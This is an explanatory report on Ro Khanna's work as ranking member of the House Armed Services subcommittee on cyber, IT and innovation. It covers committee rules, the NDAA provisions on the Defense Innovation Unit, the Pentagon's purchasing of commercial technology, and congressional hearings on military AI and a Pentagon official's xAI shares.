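# Ro Khanna as ranking member of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation

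## What does the ranking member of this subcommittee do, and how has Khanna's position changed since 2023?

Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has represented California's 17th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2017. Since February 2023 he has been ranking member of the House Armed Services subcommittee that oversees military artificial intelligence, cyber operations and Pentagon technology. A ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee, and does not run it. Republicans have held the House throughout Khanna's time in the post, so Republican chairs have set the subcommittee's agenda, first Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin until spring 2024 and then Don Bacon of Nebraska. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so Republicans will lose the chair in January 2027.

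Khanna's district covers much of Silicon Valley. Apple has its headquarters there, in Cupertino, and the chipmaker Nvidia is based in neighboring Santa Clara. Khanna knew the industry before he entered Congress. Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* lists five years as a trade and intellectual property lawyer, two as a deputy assistant secretary of commerce under Barack Obama, and three at Wilson Sonsini, the valley's largest law firm. Technology executives and investors backed his early campaigns, though in 2016 he took no money from corporations or political action committees. His argument that the Pentagon should buy more commercial technology may be right, but he has an interest in it because some of that business could go to companies that employ his constituents.

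### The subcommittee

The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) is one of seven House Armed Services subcommittees and dates from February 2021. The committee replaced a single subcommittee on cyber policy and military intelligence with two, to give both areas more attention, according to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021).

The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) gives CITI jurisdiction over Pentagon policy, programs and funding lines for artificial intelligence, cyber security, cyber operations, cyber forces, information technology, and science and technology, which includes defense-wide research and development except on missile defense. The subcommittee also handles policy, but not programs, for buying software, the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare. Two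 Pentagon offices come up constantly in this work. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds commercial technology and contracts for it on a fast track, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for data and AI across the department.

Some of the subjects Khanna cares most about are outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction. The full committee keeps exclusive jurisdiction over general acquisition policy, export controls and ongoing military operations. A member can work on easier rules for buying software in CITI, but has to go to the full committee to change how the Pentagon buys everything else or to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Khanna also sits on the full committee, where he is seventh on a list of 27 Democrats.

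The subcommittee's name varies between sources because the committee changed it. The House Armed Services Committee's archived 2022 page, *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems*, uses the old name and describes nearly the same remit as today's. The only visible difference is that information operations now belong to the Intelligence and Special Operations subcommittee. Gallagher was using the current name by June 2023. Both names shorten to CITI, and AIP's *House Armed Services Committee*, a reference page on science policy, still uses the old one.

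### What the ranking member can and can't do

The most visible part of the job is hearings. The chair picks the subject and the date, and has to consult the ranking member about the date only so that meetings don't clash. At the hearing, the chair makes an opening statement, the ranking member makes the next one, and the two of them question the witnesses before anyone else. Other members get five minutes each, including the witness's answers, but the chair and ranking member are exempt from this limit. A ranking member can use the extra time to ask follow-up questions and get a general or a Pentagon official to commit to something on the record, since the committee publishes near-verbatim transcripts.

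The minority also has a right to call witnesses, but the ranking member can't use it alone. Under a House rule that grew out of a 1970 law, a majority of the minority members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, if they ask before the hearing ends. Nine Democrats sit on CITI, so Khanna would need four others. *House Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) describes the rule as a "backstop" that members rarely invoke, because the majority nearly always agrees to invite some minority witnesses after negotiation. If the minority does invoke it, the chair still chooses the day, can add his own witnesses, and need not allow testimony outside the hearing's announced "subject and scope" (Congressional Research Service, 2025 update).

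In other matters, the ranking member's leverage depends on whether the rules call for consultation or concurrence. Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* distinguishes between rules that require a chair to act "in consultation with" the ranking member and those that require the chair to act "in concurrence with" the ranking member, who can then refuse. On Armed Services, a subcommittee chair needs the ranking member's concurrence to change the order of questioning, to exclude a witness who files a statement late, or to call a hearing on less than a week's notice, though a majority vote can also authorize the short-notice hearing. These are routine procedural matters, and Khanna has no special standing on subpoenas, which are a more serious tool of oversight. A CITI subpoena needs a majority vote and the agreement of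 the full committee's chair, and the right to be consulted belongs to the full committee's ranking member, Adam Smith of Washington.

The subcommittee's other main job is its part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lays out the sequence:

1. The president sends Congress a budget request, usually in February, and the committees hold hearings on it.
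2. Each subcommittee chair writes a draft, known as the chair's mark. The subcommittee debates it, votes on it and sends it to the full committee.
3. The full committee combines the drafts, votes on amendments and sends one bill to the House floor.
4. The Senate produces its own version. Negotiators from the two chambers, mostly from the two Armed Services committees, settle on a common text, which both chambers must pass without changes.

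A ranking member has the best chance to shape the bill before the vote in the second step, while the chair is still writing the draft. The NDAA has long passed with support from both parties, and usually only one or two members of the full committee vote against it, according to Mitchell and Timotija in *House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*. A chair who wants that kind of vote has a reason to include the other party's requests, even when the majority doesn't strictly need the other party's votes. These negotiations happen in private, so it is hard to tell afterwards who got what.

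Amendments are easier to track. Any member can offer one, and one-fifth of those present can force a recorded vote. CITI has ten Republicans and nine Democrats, so if everyone votes, Khanna needs at least one Republican to pass an amendment even when all the Democrats support it. The committee often requires an amendment that adds spending to name a matching cut. It also typically requires a letter of consent from the chair of any other committee whose jurisdiction the amendment touches, and since 2023 those chairs have all been Republicans. The consent requirement is an obstacle for AI proposals, which tend to involve commerce or foreign affairs.

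Many amendments therefore ask for something modest, such as a report or a briefing. In June 2023 Andy Kim, then a Democratic member of CITI, proposed one that would require a briefing to Congress whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on autonomous weapons. It appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023), a package of amendments for the committee to take up together. A briefing requirement makes it harder for the Pentagon to change the policy quietly, though it doesn't restrict any weapon.

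### One provision from draft to law

The legal status of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) shows how the process works. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the full committee's chair and ranking member, introduced the fiscal 2024 NDAA on April 18, 2023 (Bill Sponsor, 2023). CITI met to vote on its part of the bill on June 13 (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *FY24 NDAA Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation Markup*, 2023). Gallagher's draft included a provision to "codify the elevation of DIU", which would write the unit's higher standing in the Pentagon into law so that a later defense secretary couldn't simply undo it.

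MeriTalk's *House Panel Approves Tech, Cyber Provisions for FY24 NDAA* reports that the subcommittee approved the draft unanimously. In remarks that WisPolitics published, Gallagher thanked Khanna, the ranking member, for a "collaborative spirit" but did not credit him with any particular clause.

The full committee took up amendments the following week and reported the bill on June 30. By December, House and Senate negotiators had agreed on a text that made the head of DIU a "principal staff assistant" to the defense secretary, Defense One (2023) reported. The NDAA became law on December 22, 2023, with the DIU provision as section 913. That section took effect 180 days later, in June 2024, according to legal notes that CustomsMobile reprints. The unit's director now reports directly to the secretary, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*. The law also raised CDAO's annual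 contracting limit from $75 million to $125 million.

Rittenberg, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, found that the final law had fewer provisions on research and technology than the drafts, so it was an achievement for any of them to survive.

The provision came with no money because the NDAA only authorizes spending. The appropriations committees provide the money, and Khanna's post gives him no vote on them. In March 2024, their compromise spending bill set DIU's funding at $983 million, up from $191 million the year before, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* (2024). DIU's purpose is to sign contracts, so the fivefold increase probably mattered at least as much as the new reporting line.

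### Khanna's posts from 2023 to 2026

Khanna announced his appointment on February 2, 2023. In *Khanna to Be Ranking Member of the House Armed Services Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, 2023), he said he wanted to "strengthen the bridge between Silicon Valley and the Department of Defense" and to help startups across the "Valley of Death", the gap between a promising prototype and a large military contract. That same week he joined the House China committee, a select committee created in January 2023 to address economic and security competition with China. Gallagher chaired both panels, so he and Khanna worked together on both, and their main joint project became how the Pentagon buys technology.

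The partnership lasted a little over a year, until Gallagher left Congress in April 2024. Bacon took over CITI, and John Moolenaar of Michigan has chaired the China committee since April 20 of that year (Wikipedia, *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States*). When the new Congress met in January 2025, Bacon was again listed as a subcommittee chair (Bertuca, 2025, *House Armed Services Committee GOP roster announced*). Khanna announced his reappointment on January 21, still using the subcommittee's old name (Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, 2025, *Rep. Khanna to Serve on the House Armed Services CITI and Seapower*). He also joined the subcommittee that handles shipbuilding and bombers, though not in a leadership role.

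The larger change came on January 5, 2026, when the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, named Khanna ranking member of the China committee "for the duration of the Congress" (Office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026). Some sources give January 23 as the start date, probably because Khanna's predecessor, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had said he would step down "later this month" (South Asian Herald, *Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House China*, 2026). The appointment ends in January 2027 (The Star, *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats on House China*, 2026). In 2026, Khanna has therefore been the senior Democrat, in the minority, on two panels that deal with technology and national security.

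### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Republicans keep control until January and want to finish the fiscal 2027 NDAA before then, according to Starks (2026) in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*. Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*, reported that party leaders were still negotiating the bill in late November, when Jeffries asked for "ironclad" export controls.

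Many of the bill's unresolved issues fall within CITI's jurisdiction. The Senate version would let contractors run offensive cyber operations with their own equipment and staff, and would require an "AI bill of materials", an itemized list of components, for every AI product sold to the Pentagon. Consensus on the bill has also weakened. The House committee approved its version 44 to 12 in June 2026, with fewer than half the Democrats in favor.

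From January, Democrats will be the chairs and Republicans will be the ranking members. If the committee keeps its current rules, whoever chairs CITI will choose its hearings, write its part of the NDAA and have a party majority. Subpoenas would still need the agreement of the full committee's chair. Smith is seeking that job, and Sampson (2026) reported in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* that he is campaigning for closer scrutiny of the administration's military operations abroad.

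Smith set out his priorities the day after the election in *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026). He put oversight first, with more public testimony from senior officials, a revived subcommittee for investigations, and inquiries into the war against Iran, military strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, and favoritism in contracts. He also wants a defense budget of no more than $1 trillion and continued bipartisan work on acquisition reform. He mentioned neither AI nor cyber operations, so a CITI chair who wanted to make military AI a priority would have to argue for it, although the planned inquiries into contracts could easily reach technology companies. Congress can also withhold funds, and *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026) lists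 the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command among the projects that could collapse if it does.

Khanna is an obvious candidate to chair CITI after nearly four years as its senior Democrat, but the promotion isn't automatic because each party fills its subcommittee seats under its own rules. As of early December 2026, Democrats had not announced a chair.

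## What did Khanna and Mike Gallagher try to change in how the Pentagon buys technology?

Khanna and Gallagher wanted the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology and buy it sooner. In an interview in his first weeks as ranking member, Defense One's *A ‘Modern National Security Strategy’* (2023), Khanna said the United States leads the world in designing semiconductors, but its military doesn't necessarily use the best ones. He saw the weak point as adoption, the step from a successful trial of a technology to buying and using it at scale. He thought DIU was doing well, but the companies it found could struggle to make a large sale after their first one.

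Khanna wanted Pentagon budgets set aside for adopting new technology, more authority for the officials who bring it in, and perhaps a faster route for advanced products. More research funding was a lower priority for him because companies were now doing so much of the research. In an interview that April, Semafor's *Rep. Ro Khanna on AI worries*, he said the commercial sector was developing 11 of the 14 technologies that the Pentagon considers critical.

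### Where projects stall

DIU publishes a problem, companies propose solutions, and DIU pays the best of them to build a prototype under an "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from most of the usual procurement rules. This stage can take a few months. If the prototype works, the Army, Navy or another part of the military then has to buy it in quantity, usually with money it requested years earlier.

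In 2016, DIU funded Saildrone, a company in Alameda, California, that makes uncrewed boats carrying sensors, as one of its earliest projects. The Navy has since used the boats in operations, including against drug trafficking. Saildrone's founder, Richard Jenkins, cited a Center for Naval Analyses report on four months of this work, which put the cost of radar coverage at about $4 per square mile from a Saildrone and $88 from a destroyer. Those figures cover only operating costs, and Jenkins did not suggest that his boats could replace a destroyer. But in September 2024, Saildrone still had no program of record, meaning an established program with its own continuing place in the budget. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), the transcript of a hearing in Silicon Valley, Jenkins said that several fleets had asked for the boats but the Navy had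 no flexible money to pay for more of them.

The delay is worse for startups than for established contractors. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told Khanna's subcommittee in 2023 that a startup typically needs a customer within 18 to 24 months, while the Pentagon takes about four years. Many startups sell their intellectual property to a large contractor in the meantime.

The Army's purchase of small drones for its infantry companies went better. DIU put in $15 million in fiscal 2024, and the Army went from the idea to the first drones in soldiers' hands in six months. Douglas Beck, DIU's director at the time, described the purchase in written testimony to the subcommittee, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (Beck 2025), and compared the six months with an average of two to five years for one of the Pentagon's existing fast-track routes. (The cover is dated 2024, but the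 testimony discusses events of April 2025.) DIU's money covered the period before the Army could fund the drones from its own budget. A year later, Beck was still working with the Army to find the money for large orders.

By then DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion, an average of about $4.5 million each. Beck reported that 56% of its projects had "transitioned", which DIU defines as a successful prototype that leads to a production or service contract with any part of the US government. A small order counts as much as a large one, so the rate doesn't measure how often DIU solves the problem Khanna described. Beck's successor, Owen West, gave a stricter standard in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026), prepared for the subcommittee's May 2026 posture hearing. He wrote that the only transition that matters is one that puts combat power in the hands of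 troops.

### The 2023 hearings

Gallagher opened his first hearing as subcommittee chairman, on February 9, 2023, by presenting himself and Khanna as an established team. He put Khanna's prepared statement into the record along with a *USA Today* op-ed the two had written as first-term members. The op-ed was about reforming Congress, not defense. Their reform plan from those years called for nonpartisan redistricting, term limits and an end to the "revolving door" between Congress and lobbying firms, according to Future Caucus' *Reform Congress and then maybe Americans*.

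The House Armed Services Committee transcript *The Future of War* (2023) shows Khanna looking for something the subcommittee could legislate. He asked whether the Pentagon needed a new acquisition post. Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons company Anduril and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered that "we are wildly overthinking this problem." Brose said the Pentagon had the authority and the money, and simply needed to buy more of what it called priorities. Khanna objected that the Pentagon plans its budget four or five years ahead, while many of these technologies have a cycle of one or two years. Brose replied that Congress can change the budget request every year, and that the Pentagon already moves billions of dollars between accounts during the year with congressional approval.

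Khanna then asked what the committee could do through legislation, and whether the Pentagon should have a venture fund that takes stakes in companies, as In-Q-Tel does for the intelligence agencies. Montgomery liked the idea of a fund. Brose didn't, because he thought good defense companies could already get plenty of money from private investors but lacked a customer. On legislation, he said Congress's stronger tools were oversight and funding. His example was the Predator drone, which began as a congressional earmark and which he thought the Air Force would never have adopted on its own. Brose's employer sells the kind of weapons he wanted the Pentagon to buy, but Montgomery, who worked at a think tank, also wanted closer oversight. He said Congress had authorized a software change four years earlier to let B-52 bombers carry a new anti-ship missile, and the Air Force still hadn't finished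 the work because it cared more about new engines for the plane.

Gallagher concluded from the exchange that the Pentagon might already have enough legal authority and that its problem might be cultural. He suggested a regular session at which the military services would have to explain why they had or hadn't used their special contracting powers. That would be easier to arrange than Khanna's budget reform, which depended on the appropriators. As a recent example of that difficulty, Montgomery said Congress had authorized up to $300 million a year for munitions for Taiwan, and the appropriators provided nothing days later.

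After a hearing on AI in July, the subcommittee returned to purchasing on September 20, 2023 with the House Armed Services Committee's *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence* (2023). Gallagher wanted to "defibrillate a sclerotic defense industrial base", and he and Khanna both criticized companies for refusing to testify, according to Defense Daily's *Gallagher, Khanna Call Out Corporate Refusal to Testify on Defense Innovation*. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Cyber Information Technologies and Innovation Subcommittee Hearing* lists the chief executives of Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Saildrone as witnesses. Lockheed was the only one of the five largest defense contractors to appear, though this doesn't show which of the other four were invited and declined. Khanna and Gallagher could do little more than criticize the companies publicly, since they couldn't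 issue a subpoena by themselves.

Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, asked at the hearing for incentives to produce the right weapons in large numbers, MeriTalk reported. His colleague Brose had made much the same request in February.

### Deterrence and jobs

Gallagher wanted these changes because of China. "The only way to truly win World War III is to prevent it," he said at the February hearing, and the first question he set the subcommittee was whether the Pentagon was ready for an invasion of Taiwan. He valued commercial technology because it could arrive in time to deter an invasion.

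Khanna shares that aim. In a talk that the Hoover Institution summarized, he called for more munitions in the Pacific, along with submarines, drones and sea mines to repel a Chinese assault. But he also wants to rebuild American manufacturing, whose decline he treats as a security threat in itself. In the Defense One interview he said the country had lost industries including steel, aluminum, textiles and batteries to China, and called the loss "a colossal mistake". He wanted American diplomats to press China to open its markets, with a goal of cutting the trade deficit by 10 to 15 percent every year. At Hoover he argued for using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry toward defense needs, and for adding weapons suppliers beyond the five big contractors.

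The two men could agree on almost everything in the subcommittee because a larger, faster weapons industry serves both their purposes. They would have more to argue about if the fastest supplier made its parts abroad. Khanna's own case also has a gap, since a software contract for a Silicon Valley company does little for a town that has lost its steel mill. DIU has begun some work that fits his version better. In April 2025 it announced an effort to pair defense technology companies with advanced manufacturers in the United States, which Beck presented as a way to help both industries grow.

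### The field hearing in Silicon Valley

On September 16, 2024, five months after Gallagher left Congress, the full Armed Services Committee met in Santa Clara, in Khanna's district. Its chair, Mike Rogers, said Pentagon officials had told the committee earlier that year that they had all the authority they needed. He disagreed and asked five technology companies what should change.

Mark Valentine of the drone maker Skydio wanted larger and steadier orders. He estimated that the US military had about 5,000 small drones and was buying roughly 1,000 a year, while Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, which builds software to fly aircraft without a pilot, objected to the Pentagon writing detailed requirements before it buys anything. He wanted it to describe a military problem and let companies propose solutions, and suggested that it spend a quarter of its acquisition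 money this way over the next three years.

Palantir's Shyam Sankar proposed giving two to five percent of the defense budget to the regional commands that would fight a war, so that they could compete with the services as buyers. Peter Ludwig of Applied Intuition wanted the Pentagon to buy software separately from hardware. Jenkins asked for a "bridge fund" to pay for proven technology during the roughly two years before regular funding arrives. His request was the narrowest and the closest to what Khanna had been asking for since 2023.

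Khanna was more skeptical of the companies than his interviews might suggest. Tseng had written that a military that had a $25 billion budget and used cheap drones well could decimate one with $800 billion and no drones. Khanna said he had asked ChatGPT for the seven most important things in a fight with China, and drone swarms came sixth, though he didn't claim the ranking was authoritative. He argued that fighter jets, aircraft carriers and submarines still mattered, and asked whether the new companies could do anything about their cost and delays. If traditional weapons were going to remain 80 percent of what the military needed, he wanted to know whether Silicon Valley could compete for any of that or only for the other 20 percent.

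Tseng answered that the companies could make the F-35 fighter more effective in combat, but he couldn't say how to raise the share of the planes that were fully working, which another member had put at 29 percent. Sankar said Palantir's software helped manage most of the world's commercial air fleet and could do the same for the F-35, but that the large contractors controlled access. Khanna told the companies to talk more about improving traditional planes and weapons because, he said, the public would not accept a military made up only of drones and AI "in the next 10 years."

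This was a change of emphasis. In February 2023 he agreed with Brose that the country would have less need for traditional ships and aircraft, and called it a losing game to keep buying multibillion-dollar systems that China could overwhelm with far cheaper weapons. By 2024 he was treating Silicon Valley companies as suppliers who should also help fix the expensive systems.

In a second round of questions, Khanna asked the companies to recommend people for Pentagon jobs under the next president. Tseng said the right person would have built a defense business "from zero to a billion", and that about three people at the witness table had done so. Khanna encouraged the companies to send names to the committee's leaders. He also asked whether the Pentagon could be a first employer for young technologists from outside the top universities where Silicon Valley does much of its recruiting.

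### What changed at DIU

The Pentagon placed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) directly under the defense secretary in April 2023. Two months later, Gallagher's draft of the NDAA proposed to protect that arrangement by writing it into law. Gallagher put the provision in the draft, but the public record doesn't connect Khanna with its wording.

Congress also let DIU spend part of its much larger fiscal 2024 budget more flexibly, and the $15 million for Army drones came from this part. Beck asked Congress in 2025 to expand the experiment and extend it to the military services. He wanted lawmakers to fund "portfolios" of technology in fast-moving fields, because nobody can name the exact product two or three years before it exists. Khanna had made the same complaint in February 2023, but he was one of many, so his complaint isn't evidence that he caused the change.

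In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's innovation offices under its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. DIU became a "field activity", a more permanent kind of Pentagon organization, but West wrote that it now follows Michael's strategic direction. Michael is also the under secretary for research and engineering, the post DIU reported to before April 2023. DIU is still a principal staff assistant to the secretary by law, but it seems to have lost some of the independence it gained in 2023.

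The fiscal 2026 NDAA lets DIU award prizes directly, and West said that DIU was using prizes more. A larger sum, $1.1 billion over 18 months, goes to the Drone Dominance Program, which began in February 2026. Vendors compete in four rounds, military operators judge the drones, and the Pentagon orders more drones at lower prices each round. This is very close to the buying at scale that Khanna asked for, but the money came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 budget law that passed with no Democratic votes.

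### Testing, prices and who benefits

Buying faster leaves less time to find out whether something works. Jenkins, who favored faster buying, warned the field hearing that new equipment in Ukraine could be obsolete within six weeks because the other side had found a countermeasure, so a large order might never reach the battlefield. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, pointed out that an error rate acceptable in a commercial AI product may be unacceptable in a system that helps carry out a strike.

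The companies replied that slow buying hasn't produced good testing either. Tseng said that US exercises often dropped plans to jam GPS and communications because too much equipment would fail, and that Ukraine had left billions of dollars' worth of American equipment unused because it didn't work. Jenkins argued that his bridge fund would give the services two more years of real use before they committed to a large program. This is a good argument for small early orders, but a weaker one for weapons that choose or strike targets, because a failure in the field could kill the wrong people.

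Price is a harder problem for Khanna, who has spent years attacking contractors for overcharging. In 2017 he asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate TransDigm, a maker of aircraft parts. The inspector general found $16.1 million in excess profit, which the company agreed in 2019 to repay. Investigators could identify the excess because they had obtained the company's costs. At the field hearing, Sankar criticized contracts that pay companies based on their costs, and said he could deliver at half the price if he were allowed twice the profit margin. The government would still save money, but it would have to judge the price without knowing the cost. More than 91 percent of DIU's vendors are "nontraditional" contractors, which means they have not recently done Pentagon work under the full cost accounting rules.

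Competition can keep prices down without that information, and the drone program relies on competition. But prices could rise later if one company wins and the military can't easily switch. TransDigm was the only supplier of many of the parts it overcharged for. At the field hearing, Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a similar worry about long contracts for space launches, which had locked the Pentagon in just as it needed to change.

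Venture-backed companies stand to gain from faster buying. West counted more than $200 billion of private capital invested in newer defense companies in recent years, and those investors need large government orders to earn it back. DIU's defenders can point out that 68 percent of its vendors are small businesses, though that figure doesn't show how much of the money those businesses receive. The older contractors also have a strong position to defend. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, told the field hearing that the defense industry had spent $2.5 billion on lobbying over two decades, and Jenkins agreed that small companies weren't competing on equal terms.

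Still, all five witnesses that day were sellers, and Khanna's invitation to them to suggest Pentagon appointees fits badly with his earlier campaign against the revolving door. By then, Gallagher had himself gone from Congress to Palantir, which he joined in August 2024 to run its defense business.

Khanna does not think better buying requires a bigger budget. In the interview *Ending Wars to Build*, he said the country could meet the challenges from China and Russia without a budget near $1 trillion that would "line the pockets" of defense executives. He also complained that contractors had moved some production abroad and that nobody knew how much. Rogers took the opposite view of the budget at the field hearing, where he called it unacceptable that defense spending had fallen to about 3 percent of the economy. Spending has since moved in the direction Rogers wanted, and the defense bill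 that the House committee approved in June 2026 came to $1.15 trillion.

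## What has Khanna said about military AI and the limits on it?

Khanna has wanted the military to use more AI since his first months as ranking member. He has been less specific about limits. In the subcommittee's public hearings, he asked about ethical guidelines, access to sensitive systems and an official's conflict of interest. Other members asked most of the direct questions about how much a machine should decide in war. His strongest warnings came in 2026 and were about the race between the United States and China to build more powerful AI, not any particular weapon.

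### The July 2023 hearing

The subcommittee held a hearing on AI in war on July 18, 2023. According to the transcript, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), Gallagher opened by saying that AI could make war more destructive, keep soldiers out of danger, or escape human control. Khanna's opening was short and mostly about competition. He said China was spending "almost 10 times as much" as the United States on AI as a percentage of its military budget, and asked what investments and standards the United States needed to keep its lead.

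Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, gave figures at the hearing that roughly support this. He put AI at 1 to 2 percent of the Chinese military's budget and 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's. The midpoints differ by a factor of ten, though the ranges allow anything from five to twenty. Wang also said that China was investing three times as much money in military AI. For both claims to hold, the American military budget must be about 3.3 times as large as the Chinese one (10 ÷ 3), or between 1.7 and 6.7 times using the full ranges. The figures are compatible but could still be wrong, and Wang gave no source for them in his answer.

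Later in the hearing, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, turned Khanna's comparison of shares into a comparison of money, saying that China was investing at least three and in some cases ten times "the amount that we are". The two ratios are easy to confuse, and neither includes private investment. When Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, raised private investment, Wang agreed that American companies were investing an "incredible sum" but said that the military still needed to spend more.

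Wang had a commercial interest in the answer. Scale labeled data for the government, and its customers included CDAO, the Army and the Air Force. Wang asked Congress for more AI spending, more labeled military data and more testing of models, and Scale worked in all three areas.

Khanna first asked which data military AI needs and whether China has more of it. Wang said companies had trained consumer chatbots on essentially no military data, so the chatbots would do poorly on military problems without more training. He called the contest for military data a "jump ball", but thought the United States could win it because its forces generate 22 terabytes a day, most of which they waste. Khanna then asked whether the data a surveillance state collects on its citizens would be much use to its military. Wang said it would be of very limited help, and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute,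 a think tank, agreed. This was probably Khanna's most useful exchange of the day, since people often assume that mass surveillance gives China a general advantage in AI.

Khanna also asked what more the Pentagon should do about ethics. Under Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, the department had adopted principles that say military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Khanna wasn't sure whether it had updated them. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, said the principles were too abstract. She wanted the Pentagon to teach staff how to apply them to their own projects, set up a process for measuring risks, and design systems that can explain their decisions.

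Mahmoudian gave a firmer answer to Matt Gaetz, the Florida Republican. She said an AI system could make low-risk choices alone, but people should make the lethal ones. Gaetz thought this would make it harder to deploy AI on a large scale. She replied that a standard process would help, because the Pentagon could reuse it for each new system.

In a second round, Khanna brought up an online conversation that he and Gallagher had with Elon Musk the week before. Musk had told them that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, was five or six years away, which would be 2028 or 2029. Khanna said this surprised him. Wang called AGI ill-defined and thought such forecasts distracted from more pressing work. Kitchen called the timeline "aspirational", and Khanna answered, "If it is good." Mahmoudian didn't expect AGI within five years either, but she said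 research was heading that way and safety work should keep pace with it.

Khanna's last question was whether some military AI should require a special clearance, as nuclear technology does, to limit the number of people with access. Wang said that secrecy rules already protect models trained on classified data, and he wasn't sure the Pentagon needed more. The clearance was the closest thing to a restriction that Khanna raised in these two rounds, but people who held one could still use the AI to choose targets.

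Musk had also argued that China was on "Team Humanity" and would cooperate on AI safety because the Communist Party doesn't want machines to take over either. Gallagher and Wang disagreed, and Wang pointed to China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. Khanna took neither side in his questions, but by 2026 he was calling for an agreement with China.

### Hearings from 2024 to early 2026

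On March 22, 2024, the subcommittee questioned Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, about three weeks before he left the job. Khanna asked the witnesses for two or three concrete recommendations for legislation, or to say whether all that remained was implementation. The hearing transcript, *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (House Armed Services Committee, 2025), shows that Martell proposed no legislation in reply. He wanted his office to keep delivering useful tools, which would create demand for more.

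Khanna then asked how CDAO worked with Silicon Valley. As Martell listed companies including Palantir, Anduril, Google and Oracle, Khanna joked that he should keep naming companies in Khanna's district. Some members of Congress wanted to defund leading universities over antisemitism on campus, and Khanna's final question was what that would do to the country's lead in AI. Martell called it a "land-mine question" but said the funding had to continue.

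Martell gave his warnings about reliability in response to questions from Republicans. He told Gaetz that generative AI is dangerous where its output is hard to check, especially if novices use it in place of experts. He told Pat Fallon of Texas that a model trained on prewar data will get worse as the fighting changes what it has to recognize. The military therefore has to keep measuring a model's performance after deploying it, and Martell wished his office had gone further with this. If he was right, testing a system before deployment isn't enough, and Congress would need to ask how it performs in a war. Khanna didn't pursue this in public, though he may have in the classified session that followed.

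Douglas Matty, who held Martell's post two appointments later, appeared on May 8, 2025. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, reports that Khanna expressed interest in his opening statement in how CDAO was guiding "ethical and responsible AI integration". His questions instead covered how studying at MIT had shaped Matty's expertise, and why the government was cutting National Science Foundation money for universities like it. Matty favored balanced investment in universities, government-funded research centers and industry.

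After Khanna introduced the subject, Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat and former Army lawyer, asked how the Pentagon balances faster decisions against the law of war. In reply, Matty described legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, along with a 16-nation council on AI.

Khanna's next statement was about the networks that military technology depends on. The *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Opening Statement* is dated March 26, 2025, but it is from March 2026, because in it Khanna welcomes Kirsten Davies as the Pentagon's chief information officer, a job Katie Arrington was still doing in May 2025. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, was due to read the statement for him. Khanna discusses network security, data standards and outdated systems, and asks how hiring freezes and a resignation program have affected the workforce. He doesn't mention AI, although poor data and a shortage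 of skilled staff would limit what the Pentagon can do with it.

### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, testified about military technology on May 14, 2026, alongside Cameron Stanley, the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and Owen West of the Defense Innovation Unit. Michael said that 1.4 million of the department's three million people had used GenAI.mil, its new generative AI platform, within five months. The Pentagon had also just signed agreements with "virtually all" the leading American AI companies to put their models on classified systems.

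Khanna spent his questions on a possible conflict of interest. According to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, he cited a *Guardian* report that Michael had owned shares in Musk's company xAI and sold them earlier in 2026. Michael said he had made about five times his money. The Pentagon had a $200 million contract with xAI, and Khanna asked repeatedly whether Michael had played any part in it. Michael answered that CDAO signed the contract before he took charge of that office in the fall of 2025, and that he then recused himself from xAI matters until he had sold the shares. Khanna asked why he hadn't made the recusal public. Michael said he had contacted the department's ethics office, and shortly afterwards Khanna said, "I'm satisfied."

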